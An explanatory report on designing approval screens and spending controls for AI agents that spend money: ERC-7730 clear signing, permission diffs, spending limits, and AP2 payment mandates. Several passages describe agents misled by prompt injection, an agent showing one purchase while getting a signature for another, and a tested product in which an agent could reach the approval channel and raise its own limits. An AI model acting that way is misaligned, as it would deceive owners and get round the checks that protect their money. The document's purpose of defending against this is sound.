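The hardware wallet maker Ledger started ERC-7730. On 12 May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network's development, took over as neutral steward and launched an updated version with a group of wallet and security companies. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced the update as a way to end blind signing and gave Bybit as an example of the harm. The group's aim is "What You See Is What You Sign". The launch included a public registry of descriptors, a system for reviewing them, and free software libraries for wallet developers.

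MetaMask, Trezor, WalletConnect and Fireblocks are among the contributors, but not all of their products necessarily show descriptors. Sourcify lists working implementations by Ledger, Trezor and Ambire, along with the software libraries. Sourcify's *Making Clear Signing the default on Ethereum* called the standard ready to implement, though the specification is still labeled "Draft".

Ledger uses its app catalogue to increase adoption. According to Ledger's *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts*, it won't approve an app in its "Earn" category if any of the app's contract calls lacks clear signing. There is no such pressure for most contracts, and Sourcify's database alone holds more than 28 million verified ones. Hardware wallets that never connect to another device also have no easy way to fetch new descriptors. At the launch, the group was still working on a way to deliver them.

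### Wrong, outdated and withdrawn descriptors

Anyone can submit a descriptor to the registry. The contract's source code must already be public on Sourcify, and the author must include a test transaction for each function described, along with the text a wallet should display. Automated checks compare the results with that text, and maintainers screen for files that look malformed or malicious. The tutorial says that acceptance is not an audit or endorsement. The tests offer limited protection against a dishonest author, who also writes the expected text.

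The format lets an author mark a field as never visible. This is useful for technical values, but *ERC-8176*, a draft standard for vouching for descriptors, gives a hidden approval amount as its example of a file that is technically valid and still deceives users. Under the draft, an auditor or wallet company reviews a descriptor and signs a statement, called an *attestation*, tied to the file's hash. If anyone alters the file, the attestation no longer matches it. Each wallet decides whose attestations to accept. Cyfrin, Collins's company, published the first set.

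A correct descriptor can become wrong when a contract's administrator upgrades its code. Under the specification, developers should update the descriptor when an upgrade changes the contract's functions, but an upgrade can also change what a function does without changing its name or arguments. One participant in the ERC-8176 discussion objected that auditors would have to monitor every contract they had reviewed. The participant proposed that descriptors identify the stored data that can change a function's meaning, so the wallet could check that data before showing the text.

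An auditor can revoke an attestation on the blockchain. A wallet that requires attestations then stops using the descriptor, but it may fall back to showing raw data, as it would for a new, harmless contract. In the EIP-7730 discussion, another developer argued for a separate status, "removed - malicious", because users will be accustomed to the fallback for many years. If a wallet has a record that a descriptor was withdrawn because of an attack, it seems right for the wallet to tell the owner.

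Critics also object to the registry itself. One critic called central registries "honeypots" because an attacker who compromised one could deceive users on a massive scale. *ERC-8283* raises the concern that wallets will start blocking anything without a descriptor, turning the registry into a list of permitted contracts. It proposes a registry on the blockchain that anyone can write to, with attestations to show which entries deserve trust. A rival proposal, *ERC: Onchain Clear Signing*, would put the display text in the contract itself. This ties the text to the code but doesn't work for existing contracts that nobody can change.

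### The agent's own explanation

An agent can add the reason for a transaction, which neither decoding nor simulation can supply. A reason such as "You asked me to buy ETH with 1,000 USDC" lets the owner check that the request belongs to a task they gave, but it is not evidence of what the transaction will do.

The agent's explanation may be false because hostile text has misled the agent or because the agent has made an honest mistake. The agent that accidentally gave away its whole token balance would have repeated its mistake in any explanation. A true explanation can also be incomplete. "The exchange needs an allowance to make this trade" is accurate but omits that the proposed allowance is unlimited.

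Ekubo tells owners to treat both agents' explanations and simulation output as "context rather than authority" and to check the exact account, network, destination, value and operation. That caution is sensible for predictions, but a swap's simulated return is also the best available evidence of whether the price is fair. The agent's explanation deserves less weight than the simulation because the agent can write anything. The wallet should label the explanation as the agent's and never take an amount or a name from it. If the explanation conflicts with the decoded transaction, the owner has good reason to reject the request.

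### Checking that the screen matches the signed bytes

Readable text is useful only if it describes the bytes that the key signs. An agent's request may wait for hours, during which the agent, another program or an attacker could replace it. The owner might then read a minimum return of 0.394 ETH while the stored request contains 0.1 ETH.

Ekubo's wallet handles this with a second check. When the owner selects "Approve", the computer's operating system first confirms the owner's identity. The wallet then reloads the request and the current policy, and compares them with the document that the owner reviewed. It signs the transaction only if nothing relevant has changed, then submits those exact signed bytes to the network without involving the agent. If the connection fails, the owner can send the same bytes again.

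Any wallet can use a hash to check that the transaction it signs is the one it displayed. It fixes the full transaction and hashes it before drawing the screen, then hashes it again immediately before signing and compares the two. The hash has to cover the blockchain, the account, the destination, any ETH sent, the calldata and, if there are several actions, their order. The check must also run in the software or device that holds the key, because a match is not evidence if attackers control both the screen and the comparison, as they controlled Safe's web page.

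A second device can provide independent evidence. *ERC-8213*, a proposal by Cyfrin, would have wallets offer a short fingerprint of the data they are about to sign. For calldata it is:

calldata digest = keccak256(length of calldata ‖ calldata)

The owner computes the same digest on another machine and compares the two. This works even without a descriptor, although the owner still has to trust that the original data was right. According to Collins, Keycard Shell was the first hardware wallet to display the digest.

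The formula leaves out the transaction's destination and the amount of ETH sent. An unlimited approval for the exchange has the same calldata whether it goes to the USDC contract or to another token's contract, so both produce the same digest. The owner must check the destination separately. The full digest of an EIP-712 message, such as the one Bybit's signers received, covers the destination and operation type, so a careful comparison would have exposed the substitution.

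Few people are likely to do this. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) calls it unrealistic to expect ordinary users to compare signatures across several devices, and says that few, if any, routinely check calldata in more than one way. Digests suit a company moving millions better than someone buying $1,000 of ETH. The wallet should make the comparison automatically for that person.

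### A full approval screen for the swap

The screen below combines these sources for the example request. The exchange's name and the agent's wording are invented.

| Part of the screen | What the owner reads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Main account, on Ethereum | Transaction |
| Action 1 | Approve Example Exchange to spend **unlimited USDC** | Calldata and descriptor |
| Action 2 | Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.394 ETH | Calldata and descriptor |
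| Recipient of the ETH | This account | Calldata, compared with the owner's address |
| Expected balances | USDC: 8,400 → 7,400. ETH: 1.200 → 1.598 | Simulation, with the time it ran |
| Expected cost | About $5, or $15 at the minimum return, before network fees | Simulation, calldata and market prices |
| Permission afterwards | Example Exchange can still withdraw USDC, with no limit or expiry date | Simulation |
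| Warning | This swap needs an allowance of only 1,000 USDC | Wallet's comparison of the two actions |
| Contract | Full address; description reviewed by an auditor this wallet trusts | Transaction and attestation |
| Agent's explanation, not checked | "Buying ETH with 1,000 USDC, as you asked." | Agent |
| Technical details | Full calldata and digests | Transaction |
| Decision | **Reject** (selected) or Approve | Owner |

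The screen shows the unlimited allowance before the swap because the owner didn't ask for the allowance. "Reject" is selected by default, as in Ekubo's wallet, where the owner can't choose "Approve" until they reach the end of the review. Ekubo also keeps approval buttons out of notifications, so nobody can approve a payment from a one-line alert.

On this evidence, the owner should reject the request and tell the agent to ask for an allowance of 1,000 USDC. The agent's new request would have different calldata, so the wallet would have to simulate it again and show a new screen.

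## Showing a change in permissions

The agent's original request and its corrected one would both take 1,000 USDC out of the example wallet and add 0.398 ETH. They differ only in the allowance that remains afterwards, so a list of balance changes would look the same for both. Some approvals are also sent separately, with no balance changes to list. According to MetaMask's *Troubleshooting*, the Agent Wallet sends a separate token approval before a first deposit into a service that pays interest, and Guard Mode may require the owner's consent.

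The transaction that Bybit's signers approved moved no money either, but it gave the attackers control of the wallet.

A *permission diff* is the part of an approval diff that shows who can do what before and after a change in permissions.

### How much a permission exposes

The *exposure* that a permission creates is the most its holder could take by using it. To judge it, the owner also needs to know how quickly the holder could take that amount, when the permission ends and how to revoke it. For one token allowance, the exposure at any moment is the smaller of two numbers:

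exposure = min(allowance, balance)

After the example swap, the wallet holds 7,400 USDC, about 65% of its total value. The exchange contract could take all of it if the allowance is unlimited. If the allowance is exactly 1,000 USDC, the swap uses it up and the contract can't take any more.

| Exchange contract's access to USDC | Before | After the swap, unlimited allowance | After the swap, exact allowance |
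|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining allowance | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Could take now | 0 | 7,400 USDC | 0 |
| Could take from later deposits | Nothing | Everything | Nothing |
| End date | None needed | None | The swap used it up |
| How to revoke it | Nothing to revoke | Set the allowance to zero | Nothing to revoke |

The row on later deposits matters because the balance can grow without a new approval. If the owner receives 5,000 USDC next month, the exposure under the unlimited allowance rises to 12,400 USDC.

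The zeros in the last column are the values after a successful swap. If the approval and the swap are separate transactions and the swap fails, the allowance of 1,000 stays in place, and the wallet should warn the owner about it.

For one token, the owner's combined exposure to different spenders is the smaller of the balance and the sum of the allowances. If a second exchange also had an unlimited allowance, either exchange could take all 7,400 USDC, but the owner could lose only 7,400 in total.

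Exposure is the largest possible loss, regardless of how likely it is. An unlimited allowance exposes the same amount whether the spender is a well-tested exchange or a scammer's contract, so the diff has to show who the spender is as well as the amount.

### Allowances granted by signed message

Token owners can also grant an allowance by signature without Permit2. *ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020) added a "permit" function to the token standard. The owner signs a message containing the owner's address, the spender's address, an amount, a running number and a deadline. Anyone who has the signed message can submit it to the token contract, which checks the signature, running number and deadline, then sets the allowance. The owner needs no ETH for the network fee, which was one of the reasons for the design.

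Lundfall compares holding the message to holding a free option, because the holder can choose whether to submit it. The permission diff should show the allowance that would result if the message were submitted. A cap on outgoing value, such as MetaMask's limit, may not catch the new allowance, and the owner's wallet can't check the spender's later withdrawal because the withdrawal doesn't pass through it.

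Under ERC-2612, the deadline only limits when someone can submit the message, and the resulting allowance has no end date. The permit function of DAI, a token meant to be worth one dollar, has no amount field and sets the allowance to either zero or unlimited. It calls the submission deadline "expiry". A token called Stake uses the same function format, but its "expiry" ends the allowance itself. A wallet that relied on the format alone would therefore describe one of the two tokens wrongly.

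One Permit2 signature can cover several tokens, each with its own end date. *Allowance Transfer*, documentation from Permit2's developer, Uniswap, gives the largest amount as 2¹⁶⁰ − 1 and treats it as unlimited. That is far below the 2²⁵⁵ threshold for ordinary approvals, so wallets need a separate test for when to show "Unlimited" for a Permit2 allowance. An end date of 0 makes the allowance expire at the current block's time, but a wallet that converted the 0 directly to a date would show 1 January 1970.

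Permit2 itself withdraws the tokens, using an ordinary allowance that the owner has given it. Until the end date, a spender's exposure is therefore:

exposure = min(spender's Permit2 allowance, Permit2's own token allowance, balance)

Revoking these permissions can take two steps. ChainSecurity's *Uniswap Permit2 Audit* describes a "lockdown" function that sets chosen allowances to zero and an "invalidateNonces" function that cancels unused signatures. If the owner uses only the lockdown, someone could restore an allowance by submitting an old signature. Uniswap also numbers signatures separately for each token and spender, so cancelling those for one spender leaves the others valid. Under ERC-2612, the owner can cancel an unused message by signing another with the same number and an amount of zero, and getting it onto the blockchain first.

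For a permit it recognises, Ekubo first shows the effects: the amount and token, who may withdraw it, and when the allowance and the signature expire. It shows "never" if a date is too far ahead to be readable. It also warns that anyone who holds the signature can use it, and that its use won't appear in the wallet's activity list. For a message it doesn't recognise, the wallet warns that the message may still grant permissions. The owner must review every signed message, whatever the spending rules allow. This is reasonable because the wallet may be unable to stop the withdrawal later.

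### Session permissions and spending limits

A *session permission* lets an application or agent send transactions from an owner's account, within stated limits, without asking each time. Ethereum's *ERC-7715* defines a standard way to request one. The request specifies the blockchain, the account that will hold the permission, the type of permission and the amount, and it can include rules such as an end date.

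MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of an application that may spend 10 USDC a day for a month to buy ETH. The application can spend at most 300 USDC over 30 days, and an owner who revokes the permission on the third day loses at most 30 USDC. An ordinary allowance of 300 USDC would let the spender take all of it at once.

The confirmation screen for this kind of permission shows the start time, the amount and the length of each period. Those values limit how much money can leave the wallet, but not what the application does with it. If the application says the money is "to buy ETH", the permission doesn't enforce that purpose unless it contains a further restriction.

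The standard makes the end date optional. In its sample list of what a wallet supports, ETH allowances can have an end date and ERC-20 allowances can't. A screen should therefore show "no end date" instead of leaving the line out.

Wallets can also let the owner edit a request before granting it. The final permission may therefore differ from what the application asked for, so the diff should be based on the permission as granted. In the standard's example, the application asks for 500 million wei (a wei is the smallest unit of ETH) and the wallet grants 65,536 times as much, even though the request doesn't allow adjustments. This is probably a mistake, and the sums are tiny, but it shows how the two can differ. To fill in the "before" column, software can use a command in the standard that lists every permission not yet revoked. Another command revokes them.

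A spending limit is also a permission, although it may exist only on a company's server, with no blockchain transaction to simulate. Suppose the owner of the example wallet, which holds 11,395 dollars after the swap, raises the agent's limit from 1,000 to 5,000 dollars per 24 hours. A misled agent would need twelve daily payments to empty the wallet under the old limit but only three under the new one, which would give the owner much less time to notice.

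### Delegating or transferring an account

*EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) lets ordinary Ethereum accounts use a contract's code. The owner signs an authorisation containing the contract's address, and the network stores a pointer to that contract in the account. Calls to the account then run the contract's code with the account's own assets. One purpose was to let an ordinary account make an approval and a swap in a single transaction. Both then succeed or fail together, so a failed swap leaves no allowance behind.

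The risk is that the code has unrestricted access to the account. The delegation lasts until the owner points the account to another contract or clears the delegation by authorising the zero address. It stays in place even if the transaction that installed it fails, so a preview that showed "transaction failed, no changes" would be wrong. An authorisation with a blockchain number of 0 can be valid on several blockchains, and the diff has to make that clear.

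Buterin and colleagues conclude that wallets shouldn't let applications propose these authorisations at all, because few users could check the code. They leave that job to the wallet's developers. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 150,000 events involving 26,000 addresses and found that a few families of contracts linked to crime dominated the authorisations. The paper also reports two to three million delegations a day across major blockchains, so its sample can't establish what share of all delegations is criminal. But the losses it documents support refusing such requests from applications, however well a screen explains them.

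Transferring ownership of a wallet is a larger change. Privy, which supplies wallets to application developers, lets a wallet's owner change its policies and signers, export its private key, delete it, or name a new owner. The previous owner can't take ownership back without the new owner's cooperation. Exporting a key to someone else is similar, because nobody can recall a copied key. The remedy is to move the money to a new account before the other person moves it.

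A permission diff can describe all these changes in the same terms. After the swap, the example wallet's diff would contain the following entries.

| Permission | Most the holder could take | When it ends | How the owner can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited USDC allowance | 7,400 USDC, plus later deposits | No end date | Set the allowance to zero |
| Unsubmitted ERC-2612 message for unlimited USDC | The same, once someone submits it | Can't be submitted after the deadline | Use up its running number |
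| Session permission for 10 USDC a day | 300 USDC over 30 days | After 30 days | Revoke it in the wallet |
| Account delegation | The whole $11,395, plus later deposits | No end date | Authorise the zero address |
| Ownership of the account | The whole $11,395, plus later deposits | No end date | Only with the new owner's cooperation |
| Limit of $5,000 per 24 hours | Everything, in three daily payments | When the owner changes it | Lower the limit |

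### Loosening and tightening

A change loosens the rules if it allows any action that the old rules would have refused or sent to a person. Such a change should need the owner's approval, but a change that only tightens the rules should not. A mistaken tightening usually causes a refused payment or an extra prompt, which the owner can correct, while a mistaken loosening can cost the owner money. An owner who suspects trouble should also be able to restrict the agent quickly.

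Tightening an agent's permissions can still do harm, because a trading agent that can't sell a falling asset may lose more money. Coinbase avoids this by never letting a spending limit stop an agent from canceling an order or closing a position. The owner can set the limit to zero to pause new orders, and the agent can still exit existing trades.

It isn't always obvious whether an edit loosens or tightens an agent's permissions. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a payment protocol for agents in which a list of permitted addresses applies only if it contains at least one address. Deleting the last address looks like a restriction but lets the agent pay anyone. The protocol also approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so adding a strict policy beside a generous one restricts nothing. Circle's agent wallets check which contract the agent calls, so adding the USDC contract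 to the permitted list lets the agent grant allowances to any spender unless a separate rule restricts recipients.

For these reasons the diff should show which actions become possible, not just which lines of the policy changed. Comparing two whole rule sets this way is difficult, and the result is sometimes inconclusive. Ekubo's *Signing policies* requires the same authentication for an ambiguous change as for one that loosens the rules, which is the safer default.

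| System | To loosen the rules | To tighten the rules |
|---|---|---|
| AESP | Owner confirms, with a face or fingerprint check for the most serious changes | Owner signs the new policy |
| MetaMask Agent Wallet | Owner approves by email link or phone | Switching to the stricter mode takes effect at once |
| Coinbase for Agents | Owner changes the settings after logging in | The same, and the loss limit stops trading automatically |
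| Ekubo | Owner reviews the diff and authenticates | Owner installs the policy without authenticating again |

Wang requires the face or fingerprint check only for raising a spending limit, widening the agent's role, or clearing the address list. Ordinary confirmation is enough for adding an address, removing a restriction on hours, lowering the minimum balance, turning off review of first payments, or extending the policy's end date. Requiring only ordinary confirmation for a new address is questionable because a thief needs just one, although the spending limits still cap the loss.

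MetaMask comes closest to the simple rule. Raising the 24-hour limit or switching to Beast Mode needs the owner's approval, while a switch to Guard Mode applies immediately. Agents operate the wallet through the same commands, so an agent could presumably switch to Guard Mode itself. Coinbase doesn't let the agent raise or lower its limits. According to The Paypers, Coinbase's automatic stop halts trading without anyone's approval, but only the user can turn trading back on.

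It makes sense to let only the owner tighten an agent's rules, because a misled agent that could do so might block payments the owner needs, or cause so many requests to loosen the rules again that the owner stops reading them. AESP and Ekubo both prevent this. After any policy change, Ekubo also stops every scheduled automation on the account until the owner has reviewed each one. Otherwise, a new rule written for another purpose could let an old scheduled job run again.

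Ekubo advises against loosening a policy just to complete a pending request, because the owner can approve that request once and leave the policy unchanged.

Tightening the agent's rules also doesn't revoke permissions the agent has already granted. In AESP, the owner can freeze an agent at any time, but the freeze doesn't recall signed transactions or existing allowances. Circle gives a similar warning about its own policies. If the owner of the example wallet had approved the unlimited allowance and later frozen the agent, the exchange contract could still take 7,400 USDC. A freeze screen should therefore list the open allowances, with a way to revoke each one.

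### Keeping approval out of the agent's reach

An owner's approval protects the money only if the agent can't give that approval itself. Otherwise, the agent could raise its own limit and then make a large payment without breaking any rule. The policy engine would apply the rules correctly, and the record would wrongly show that the owner had consented. Tests in autumn 2026 found a product in which an agent could reach the approval channel.

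In AESP, the agent can request a new policy, but the component that signs payments accepts one only with a signature from the owner's device. The same component works out the recipient and amount from the transaction itself, so the agent can't get a payment through by describing it falsely. Policies and spending totals stay in storage that the agent can't write to. Wang states that these guarantees no longer hold if the agent can call the signing functions directly or an attacker controls the owner's phone.

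Coinbase keeps its limits on its own servers, where the agent can read them but not change them. The owner changes them through an account protected by a password and a second check. Ekubo lets an agent propose a complete replacement policy, which has no effect until the owner installs it. The agent can also ask for a review of a transaction that the policy would have allowed, which is safe because the request can only add a check.

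Ekubo's *Security and privacy* describes the same protection for the information that reviews depend on. Owners must authenticate to add a network or change a trusted token's name, since false information there could make a later approval screen misleading. But according to the page, these controls don't protect against malicious software running under the owner's own computer account, and stored keys have weaker protection on Windows and Linux than on macOS. On Windows and Linux, Ekubo advises owners to use valuable accounts only if they trust every program and agent that runs under their computer account.

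A separate phone is easier to keep out of an agent's reach than a window on the computer where the agent runs. But the phone has to show the permission diff. If it shows only "Confirm this change?", the owner must rely on the computer's screen to know what the change is.

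## Approving an agent's card and bank payments

When an agent pays by card or bank transfer, its software usually has the amount and the payee before anyone approves the payment, so the buyer doesn't need a simulation to see how much money will leave the account. Showing what the buyer will get in return is harder because it depends on the seller's terms, such as whether a ticket is refundable, whether a subscription renews, when the goods arrive and which substitutes the shop may send. No simulation can compute whether the seller will honour those terms.

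Mistaken card and bank payments are often easier to reverse than blockchain transactions. A cardholder can often dispute a charge with the card issuer, and a seller can refund it, although a bank transfer is usually harder to recover. The result of a dispute depends partly on what the buyer agreed to, so the approval record still matters after the payment.

### A trip for under 3,000 dollars

PYMNTS gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The consumer has approved a budget, but the agent still chooses the airline. It can also buy a nonrefundable ticket, add insurance, or split the cost into several payments.

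Suppose an online travel agency offers the same trip in two versions. The insurance covers illness but not a change of mind. The prices are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | $1,460, nonrefundable | $1,660, refundable |
| Hotel, refundable | $1,320 | $1,320 |
| Travel insurance | $140 | None |
| Total | $2,920 | $2,980 |
| Loss if the buyer changes their mind | $1,600 | Nothing |

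An agent looking for the lowest total would choose version A, but a buyer whose dates might change would probably pay $60 more for version B. If the approval screen shows only "$2,920 to Example Travel", the buyer can't tell that this choice exists. The screen should show the refund terms next to the price, along with anything the buyer didn't ask for, such as the insurance.

### Approving an amount and a payee

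The EU's second Payment Services Directive already requires banks to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to the amount and the payee. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the manual for a payment standard that Google created, calls this *dynamic linking*. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. A change to either must invalidate the code. If a hotel blocks money on a card before it knows the final bill, the code must match the exact amount the customer agreed to block.

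This protects the buyer if a misled agent changes the payee or raises the price after approval. It wouldn't detect a switch from a refundable fare to a nonrefundable one at the same price.

Another EU law, Regulation 2024/886, deals with transfers to the wrong account. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a customer authorises a euro transfer. If the name almost matches, the bank shows the customer the account holder's real name. If it doesn't match, the bank warns that the money may go to someone else, but the customer can still go ahead. When an agent prepares the transfer, the warning has to reach the customer, because a misled agent could ignore it. A match shows only that the named payee holds the account, so a dishonest seller using its own name would pass the check.

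### What a mandate covers

A *mandate* is a signed record of what a buyer has authorised an agent to purchase and on what terms. Google's standard for mandates is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). In *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced that it was transferring AP2 to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it. A *payment mandate* covers the payment, and the payment companies check it. These companies include the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies a payment token for the purchase. Either mandate can be *closed*, which covers one finished basket, or *open*, which sets limits for a basket the agent has yet to put together.

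AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. The buyer therefore approves mandates on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved. It could be part of the shopping app, a separate wallet or the phone's operating system.

### Buying the trip with the buyer present

If the buyer is available to see the final basket, the purchase goes as follows.

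1. **Basket.** The agent assembles the trip, and the travel agency returns a signed checkout listing the items and the total.
2. **Draft.** The agent selects a card, drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. **Approval.** The surface shows the buyer the basket and the payment. The buyer approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs two closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout.
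4. **Payment token.** The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token.
5. **Order.** The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the travel agency. The agency compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
6. **Receipts.** The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the agency then issue signed receipts.

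If someone replaces the refundable fare after the third step, the checkout's hash changes and the mandate no longer matches, even if the price stays the same. AP2 protects more than dynamic linking does here, but only if the refund terms are part of the checkout. AP2 leaves the checkout's contents to other protocols. One example in its documentation, for a $199 pair of shoes, includes the words "30-day returns", but a checkout without refund terms would also be valid.

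The trusted surface also has to show text that matches what the buyer signs. In another of AP2's examples, the agent's request to a wallet contains text for the confirmation screen and, separately, the mandates to sign. The text lists a pet rabbit, its price and the total, but no return or delivery terms. If a wallet displayed that text without comparing it with the mandates, a misled agent could show the buyer one purchase and get a signature for another, much as Bybit's signers saw one transfer and signed a different transaction. The wallet should build the screen from the mandates.

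### Letting the agent buy later

A buyer may instead want the agent to wait for a good price and book the trip on its own. The agent repeats back what it thinks the buyer wants, then drafts open mandates with the limits. The buyer approves these on the trusted surface, which signs them. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task, and its example mandates last an hour.

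Once the agent finds a trip, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The credential provider checks the payment limits, and the travel agency checks the limits on the purchase. Both must reject any limit they don't recognise. The agency can then ask for the buyer to return and approve the finished basket. It can also do this if the request is too vague for it to know what the buyer wants.

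If the only limit is 3,000 dollars, versions A and B both pass. The software also has to read the limit in the right unit. AP2 defines the limit for a single payment in cents, so the correct value is 300000, but the documentation's example for that field is 100.50. Software that read 300000 as dollars would raise the buyer's limit a hundredfold.

A larger problem is that the agent could overspend if the trip is split into separate purchases. An open checkout mandate with a list of items can't yet cover several checkouts, so buying the flights and the hotel separately would take two mandates. If each had a payment limit of $3,000, the agent could spend $6,000 without breaking either limit. The buyer could instead divide the budget into $1,670 for flights and $1,330 for the hotel. AP2 also has a cumulative budget for repeated payments, but it works only if someone keeps a reliable total. EMVCo,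 the technical body behind the EMV card specifications, has drafted a framework for shared "Intent Services" that would let payment companies track such budgets. EMVCo invited public comments on the draft until 30 September 2026.

A misled agent might also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids the agent from signing a second, overlapping purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. Ordinary code should therefore hold the agent's signing key and check the receipts, so that the language model can't sign by itself.

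### Choices that a budget leaves unapproved

AP2 has limits for some of the choices in the trip, if the buyer or the agent's software thinks to include them.

| Choice left to the agent | Limit available in AP2 version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Which company to pay | List of allowed sellers |
| Which flights, hotel and dates | List of acceptable items |
| Whether the fare is refundable | No separate limit, but the list can contain only refundable fares |
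| Insurance and other extras | The list excludes anything not on it |
| How many charges to make | Maximum number of payments and a cumulative budget |
| Later fees or renewals in the contract | None |
| What the seller may substitute | None |
| Which law applies and who settles disputes | None |

The list of items is the most useful limit, but it identifies each item by a code such as a product number. For the trip, someone would need to know the code of every acceptable fare in advance. In an example from AP2's documentation, a buyer wants concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The agent's software can enforce the price limit directly, but it would have to turn the seating preference into a list of seats.

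The maximum number of payments limits how many times the agent can pay, regardless of what the contract obliges the buyer to pay later. A separate limit on the "execution date" controls when the agent pays, not when the buyer travels, so a screen that labels it only "Date" could mislead.

Developers can define new limits, such as requiring a full refund on cancellation. A seller must reject a limit that its software doesn't recognise, so the purchase would either fail or prompt a request for approval, which is safer than ignoring the limit. For now, a buyer who cares about refund terms would do better to have the agent find the trip and bring back the basket for approval.

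### Recording the seller's terms

The *Legal Context Protocol*, launched in June 2026, covers the seller's side of the agreement. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the seller publishes its terms with their hash. Before paying, the agent downloads the terms, recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one. The hash then goes into the payment record, and both sides keep a copy of the terms. If the travel agency later changed its cancellation policy, the buyer could prove which version applied to the purchase.

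The Legal Context Protocol doesn't block deals, according to the American Arbitration Association, which oversees it with the company Integra Ledger. PYMNTS reports that the protocol stops high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but that check comes from a separate part of the draft standard, *Buyer Policy*. It describes rules that the buyer sets and the buyer's own software enforces. It suggests asking a person about any purchase above a chosen amount, any first purchase from a seller, and any terms under an unfamiliar country's law. The agent can't sign until that person answers.

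*Appendix A* of Legal Context Protocol describes a company that lets its agent sign commitments of up to $10,000. The agent proposes committing the company to spend at least $25,000 a year on a service. The policy engine stops the signature, and an employee reads the terms and the dispute clauses before approving. The agent then signs the hash of the terms, the details of the agreement and the time.

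The strictest rules in that example also require the seller to provide a web address for returns. The software checks that the address exists, but the rules don't specify what refunds the seller must allow. Version A of the trip could therefore pass with a nonrefundable fare if the travel agency had a returns page. Similarly, a hash proves which document the agent accepted but doesn't improve the terms.

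### Products for consumers

A buyer using OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet could notice such terms when approving each payment, if the screen shows them. With Wirex's Navoka, a nonrefundable fare that fits the user's rules might go through without a prompt.

American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the customer first approves a record of the instructions, such as the seller and the maximum budget. The system then creates an identifier and a token for that record, and the agent exchanges the token for a payment credential restricted to the approved purchase. The card issuer therefore learns what the customer wanted before the agent buys anything. The framework had no live integrations at publication, as ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what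 customers asked* (2026) reports.

American Express also plans to cover charges caused by an agent's mistake, if the agent is registered and has sent the customer's authenticated instructions. Customers must first try to return the purchase where possible. The company may reject claims based on subjective instructions, such as a request for the "best" item. A customer who asked for a refundable fare would have a clearer claim than one who asked for a nice trip.

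### What a mandate proves in a dispute

If the buyer cancels version A and wants the $1,460 fare back, whoever decides the dispute can collect both mandates and their receipts, check the signatures and recompute the hashes. If everything matches, the records show which basket the travel agency offered, which approval covered it, and that nobody has altered either since.

If the buyer was present and the checkout included the refund terms, the buyer would find it hard to deny approving a nonrefundable fare. If the agent bought the trip alone, the buyer signed only the limits and the agent signed for the fare. The mandates then prove that the purchase cost less than $3,000, but not that the buyer wanted a nonrefundable ticket.

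The value of the signature also depends on who made it. AP2 allows the buyer to sign a mandate with their own credential, but it also allows the company that supplies the agent to sign with the company's key after getting the buyer's consent. In the second case, the signature is strong evidence that the company recorded an approval, but the buyer could still dispute what the company's screen displayed. This matters most when the buyer blames that company for the agent's mistake.

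AP2 supplies evidence for card networks to use in deciding, under their own rules, who pays for a mistake. Version 0.2 leaves open how long companies must keep the records and how a buyer can obtain them. PYMNTS reports that Target and other retailers already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

The law is less settled. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* notes that US and EU rules on accepting online terms were developed for human buyers. No binding authority has decided whether an agent commits the person it acts for when it buys under posted terms that no person has reviewed. A signed acceptance is stronger evidence of consent, but questions about the agent's authority remain, and consumer-protection law can override accepted terms.

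Other disputes are about what happened after the payment. If the hotel room is still under construction when the buyer arrives, the mandate can prove what the buyer paid for, but the buyer would still need photographs or messages to prove the room's condition.

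## Writing spending rules and testing them before they take effect

A mandate covers one purchase or a short series. An owner whose agent spends money every day needs standing rules, and even a simple rule such as "at most $1,000 a day" is ambiguous. A day can be a calendar day or any 24-hour period, and the software can either refuse a payment over the limit or ask the owner about it. Wallet companies have made different choices, which is a good reason to test the rules before an agent spends under them.

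### How a policy engine reaches a decision

A policy engine checks a request's account, recipient, asset, amount, contract, function and time against the rules, then allows the request, refuses it or refers it to a person. It should take these facts from the transaction and its simulation, not from the agent. Every common type of rule misses some requests that it should catch.

| Type of rule | Example | What can still go wrong |
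|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | At most $200 | A hundred payments of $200 |
| Allowlist | Only ten named payees | An overpayment to one of the ten |
| Time window | Only from 9:00 to 17:00 | A burst of payments at 9:00 |
| Running total | At most $1,000 in 24 hours | The loss of $1,000 every day |
| Minimum balance | Keep at least $5,000 | The loss of everything above $5,000 |

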